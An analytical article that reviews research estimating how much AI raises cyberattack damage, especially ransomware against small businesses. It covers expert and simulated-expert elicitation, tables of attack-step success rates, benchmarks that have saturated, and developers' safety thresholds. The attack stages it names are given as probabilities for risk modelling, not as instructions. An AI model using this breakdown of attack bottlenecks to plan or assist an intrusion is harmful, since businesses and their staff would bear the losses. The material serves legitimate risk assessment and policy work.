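Murray and colleagues used past data to estimate the baseline, meaning attacks without useful AI, and one expert reviewed each scenario. To estimate what AI adds, they invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine assessed only ransomware against a small business. That scenario has ten uncertain factors, and the researchers chose five tasks from each benchmark, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts then discussed their reasons online and made a second set of estimates. This is a form of the Delphi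 method, which is meant to let experts learn from each other without following the most forceful speaker.

Some of the experts' reasons are more informative than their numbers. Several thought the hardest part of joining a ransomware operation was being accepted, not having the skills. The ransomware group LockBit had asked new partners for a one-bitcoin deposit, a requirement AI doesn't remove. Others replied that newcomers could work alone, using old, freely available ransomware code. Sceptics argued that company policy and professional negotiators affected ransom payments more than the attacker's persuasiveness did.

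The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, partly because a probability can't go above one. The estimation exercise also seemed too demanding. One expert gave a number three times lower than the baseline for the same factor, and another gave the same answer for every task linked to a factor, however hard the task.

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five experts, including a malware analyst and a network defender. They tested this method on the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the factors multiply, the gap in total damage was larger still, and the human panel expected much bigger increases, in some cases by more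 than a factor of ten. If the same bias affects the other eight scenarios, their results are too low.

### Ransomware against a small business

In this scenario, a group of about ten people attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The group exploits a known flaw in a website or other internet-connected system, copies the victim's files, and then locks them.

Murray and colleagues estimate the baseline number of such groups from a chain of assumptions. They start with about 700 partners of ransomware operators and assume that 200 of them are ten-person groups. They assume that 80 of these groups attack companies of the right size, that 32 of the 80 both steal and lock files, and that about ten of the 32 get in through software flaws. Their 90% range is one to 40 groups.

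The model uses 200 attempts per group per year, a figure based on three estimates. Staff time would allow about 150 attempts, past successes suggest 350, and a group that wants one ransom a month would need 400. The second and third estimates assume a success rate of about 10%, but multiplying the probabilities of the model's steps gives only 6.4%. At that rate, the two estimates would rise to about 550 and 625. The number of attempts and the chance of success are therefore not estimated independently, so an error in one carries over to the other.

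The table gives the most likely value for each factor. The values with AI come from the simulated experts, not the human panel. "Late 2025" means the best AI available when the researchers ran the model, and "top score" means an AI that solves even the hardest benchmark tasks used.

| Factor | Without AI | Late 2025 | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running the attacker's code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
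| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Lateral movement | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Locking the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other steps, multiplied | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| **All steps, multiplied** | **6.4%** | **10.4%** | **13.2%** |
| Groups | 10 | 12.0 | 17.7 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $703,000 | $761,000 |
| Ransom, if paid | $550,000 | $627,000 | $625,000 |
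| Chance that the victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| **Annual damage, multiplied** | **$104 million** | **$246 million** | **$555 million** |

The four other steps stay at their baseline because the researchers didn't ask for new estimates of steps that already worked at least 85% of the time. On these numbers, the AI of late 2025 multiplies annual damage by 2.4 and a top-scoring AI multiplies it by 5.3. The 5.3-fold rise combines four smaller increases: the chance of success roughly doubles, the number of groups rises by 77%, attempts per group by 25% and damage per success by 16%.

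These totals come from multiplying the most likely values, while Murray and colleagues ran 100,000 simulations that also covered less likely ones. With the AI of late 2025, the most likely total in the simulations is $103 million, almost the same as the $102 million they calculate for the baseline with slightly different rounding. The two figures are different statistics, so their closeness doesn't show that AI adds nothing. The curve they use for quantities has an average of (a + 4m + b) / 6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If those values are 1, 10 and 40, the average is 13.5, well above the most likely value of 10. When several such factors are multiplied, a few very large outcomes raise the average far above the most likely result.

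In the simulations, 90% of results for late 2025 fell between about $9 million and $1.7 billion, a roughly 200-fold difference. AI's estimated effect is small compared with that uncertainty.

The scenario's structure also limits what we can learn from the model about AI-found flaws. Murray's team set the chance of finding a vulnerable system and obtaining an exploit at 100%, because they count an attempt only after the group has both. In the model, easier discovery can therefore increase the damage only by raising the number of groups or attempts, or by making the first entry more reliable.

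The scenario also has no separate step for staying undetected. The researchers included detection in other steps to avoid counting it twice. For example, running the attacker's code has only a 50% chance of success, partly because antivirus software may stop it. This is reasonable, but it means nobody can use the model to estimate how much damage would rise if AI agents became stealthier. The scenario also assumes that defenders neither patch faster nor use AI themselves, so the result is an estimate of what attackers gain before anyone responds.

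### What the nine scenarios found

With the AI of late 2025, expected damage rose in seven scenarios and fell in espionage and in ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' reasoning was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall probably comes from the width of the estimates. The baseline included unlikely but very high values, and the simulated experts' ranges were often narrower, which lowered the average even where they predicted little change. The fall is therefore weak evidence that AI makes spies less effective.

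Phishing by amateurs had the largest increase. Beyond that, Murray and colleagues found no clear pattern in whether weak or strong attackers gained more. They found no clear sign that AI lets ransomware groups move from small companies to large, better-defended ones.

No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The researchers compared the factors using Shapley values, which divide a joint effect among the factors that produce it. When factors multiply, each one's share depends on the logarithm of its increase. For the top-scoring AI in the small-business table, the chance of success accounts for about 44% of the increase, the number of groups for 34%, attempts per group for 13% and damage per success for 9%. These percentages are based on most likely values, but the researchers use averages, so their own shares may differ.

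The number of attempts per attacker was not the main driver in any scenario. The simulated experts said that more attempts would require more servers and attract more police attention. That is plausible, but their estimates fell furthest below the human panel's when they were estimating quantities like this one. Some of the human experts thought AI could automate the most time-consuming work, which would allow many more attempts. In the FortiGate campaign early in 2026, one person or small group using AI got into more than 600 devices in five weeks. The model therefore doesn't justify concluding that the number of attacks will stay about the same.

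The report is also inconsistent about which steps AI makes easier. Its summary lists initial access, execution (running the attacker's code) and impact (locking files or causing other damage). The main text adds lateral movement and privilege escalation. In the small-business scenario, impact rose less than the other four tactics, from 80% to 84%. The ranking also depends on what the researchers asked. A step could hardly rank high if they left it out or if its baseline was already high.

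### Benchmarks that models have outgrown

Murray and colleagues meant their model for forecasting. As AI improves, a user can enter new benchmark scores and get a new estimate of damage. When they ran it in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved 55% of the Cybench tasks it attempted. By July 2026, the best score was about 93%, according to Anterola and colleagues, who excluded Cybench from their own work because its scores no longer separated the strongest models.

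In the ransomware scenario, Cybench scores determine five factors: lateral movement, locking files, the chance of payment, the size of the ransom and the recovery cost. Those scores are now close to the maximum. An AI that solves every Cybench task would get 71% for lateral movement, and a much better AI would get the same. Yet AI attack skills kept improving on harder tests, such as AISI's simulated company network, "The Last Ones".

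BountyBench has the opposite problem. Its published scores are still low, but Murray and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had added results for newer models. Their way of converting a score into an estimate adds another error. They ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, and the best system had solved those in positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had solved only two of those, along with three much harder ones.

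Some of the links would be doubtful even with up-to-date scores. Cybench includes cryptography puzzles, and scores on these are some evidence of how well a model can lock files but almost no evidence of whether a company will pay. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that neither benchmark suits ransom negotiation. Their panel added that developers now train models heavily on technical tasks, so a model can get better at hacking without getting better at persuasion.

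Attacks in 2026 probably couldn't show whether the forecast for the small-business scenario was right. A top-scoring AI raises the most likely number of groups from ten to about 18, but the baseline range already runs from one to 40. Even an exact count of the groups would not show whether AI had increased their number, because nobody knows how many there were before. A useful test needs better records of failed attacks and of the people behind them, or experiments that compare similar attackers with and without AI.

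### Two chances of success for one attack

Anterola and colleagues tried to use such models to set common safety limits for AI developers. They estimated in two ways the chance that an AI-assisted attacker takes over a company's network. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gave 8.4%, while Claude Mythos Preview's six completions in ten runs of "The Last Ones" gave 60%. They describe the two figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

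Much of the gap arises because the two numbers measure different things. The 8.4% comes from SaferAI's small-business scenario without AI and leaves out two of its steps, exploring the network and controlling the compromised machines. Including them would lower it to 6.4%. The 60% comes from one of the strongest AI models of its time on a single simulated network.

A rough calculation shows how much the known differences could explain:

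| Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Steps as multiplied, without AI | 8.4% |
| Using SaferAI's values for a top-scoring AI | 17% |
| Also leaving out initial access, because the test starts inside the network | 23% |
| Also leaving out execution, because no security software blocks the attacker's code | 38% |
| Mythos Preview's result in the test | 60% |

Six successes in ten runs are consistent with a true rate of about 31% to 83%. That range includes the adjusted 38%, so the two results don't necessarily contradict each other. The adjustments could still be wrong, since leaving out execution completely may go too far.

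The test and the 8.4% figure also differ in smaller ways. The figure describes a ransomware attack, in which the group has to steal files and lock them, while the test ends with control of the network. The hardest steps are different too. In the test, they are lateral movement and removing data. When Anterola and colleagues varied the percentages for those two steps within plausible limits, the product ranged from about 5% to 12%. Test results also depend on the amount of computation, because models complete more of the test when they can work for longer. The test network always has a route to the goal, while SaferAI's percentages are meant to average over many companies, some of which have no such route.

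The 60% figure is almost certainly too high for predicting attacks on real companies. The 8.4% figure is a poor estimate of what AI can do because it doesn't account for AI. An estimate for Mythos Preview against ordinary small businesses would probably lie between the two, but neither method shows where.

The choice of baseline affects how much AI seems to add. Anterola and colleagues also estimate the yearly damage if anyone could use a model like Mythos Preview. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divide it among ten kinds of attack. For ransomware against large companies, they assume a 50% success rate without AI and use 60% with it, so AI makes each attempt 1.2 times as likely to succeed. With a baseline of 8.4%, AI would make each attempt about seven times as likely to succeed.

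They estimate the extra damage at $67.9 billion a year. Replacing 60% with 8.4% would lower that only to about $52 billion, because $49.65 billion comes from phishing, common malware and other attacks by less skilled criminals. But the researchers assumed that split, choosing the ten amounts so that they add up to $500 billion. They also count only the additional attempts that AI makes possible. If existing attempts at ransomware and data theft against large companies also succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, the damage would rise by another $30 billion.

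Anterola and colleagues also account for who can use the model, whereas SaferAI's researchers assume that every attacker has full access. In Anterola and colleagues' calculation, releasing the model for anyone to download doubles the extra damage, and limiting it to approved users reduces the extra damage to about $0.3 billion. These factors are also guesses, but they show that the terms of release could matter more than any single step of an attack, provided that the checks on users work.

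### What developers count as dangerous

AI developers don't use these damage estimates to decide when a model needs stronger protection. They publish safety frameworks that describe dangerous abilities in words. Anterola and colleagues compared three of these in July 2026, and the wording below dates from the versions they used:

| Framework | What counts as dangerous | Limits on attackers that the wording doesn't mention |
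|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "High" (April 2025) | Removing bottlenecks by automating either whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Choosing worthwhile victims, getting paid, avoiding arrest |
| OpenAI, "Critical" (April 2025) | Producing zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Getting paid, avoiding arrest |
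| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add severe expected harm | All individual limits, though expected harm depends on them |
| Anthropic (February 2026) | No threshold for cyberattacks | Not applicable |

OpenAI's "High" level refers directly to bottlenecks, but a model can reach it in two ways. One is to automate a whole operation against a defended target, which involves most of the steps of an attack, including getting past the defences. The other is to automate discovery and exploitation, which are only the first steps. A model could therefore qualify even if attackers still had great difficulty reaching targets, staying hidden or making money. This is sensible for an early warning, because a developer can test exploitation before release but can't test whether criminals will get paid. However, reaching "High" is not evidence of a particular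 amount of harm. The definition also has no baseline for comparison, such as older AI or ordinary hacking tools.

Google DeepMind's definition is closer to SaferAI's approach. It concerns the harm that AI adds compared with a world without generative AI, so in principle it takes every limit into account. Estimating that harm involves all the difficulties of the ransomware example, and the definition gives no figure for "severe". Because it refers to high-impact attacks, it could also exclude large numbers of small frauds, which make up most of the extra damage in the estimate by Anterola and colleagues.

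An earlier version of Anthropic's framework listed worrying abilities, including finding chains of zero-days and carrying out large intrusions that are hard to detect. The second of these was the only explicit mention of stealth in the three companies' wording. Anthropic said at the time that it was not yet clear where to set the threshold, and it dropped the category in February 2026.

Two releases in April show the difference a threshold makes. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High", added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on "The Last Ones", but Anthropic had no formal threshold for it to trigger. Anthropic still limited access to the model through Project Glasswing, though no published rule required it to.

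Anterola and colleagues propose, as a common minimum, that developers be required to strengthen their safeguards once a model's rate of completing "The Last Ones" is clearly above zero, using a fixed amount of computation and a preset number of runs. They require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, intending to keep one lucky run from deciding the result. With the type of interval they chose (Clopper–Pearson), however, a single success in any number of runs meets that condition. If the lower end had to exceed 5%, for example, a model would need at least three successes in ten runs.

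The proposal is easier to check than any of the companies' definitions, but it covers less of an attack because its test leaves out getting in, avoiding defenders and making money. The rule could also take effect too late for models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3, which would have triggered it with its one complete run in July.
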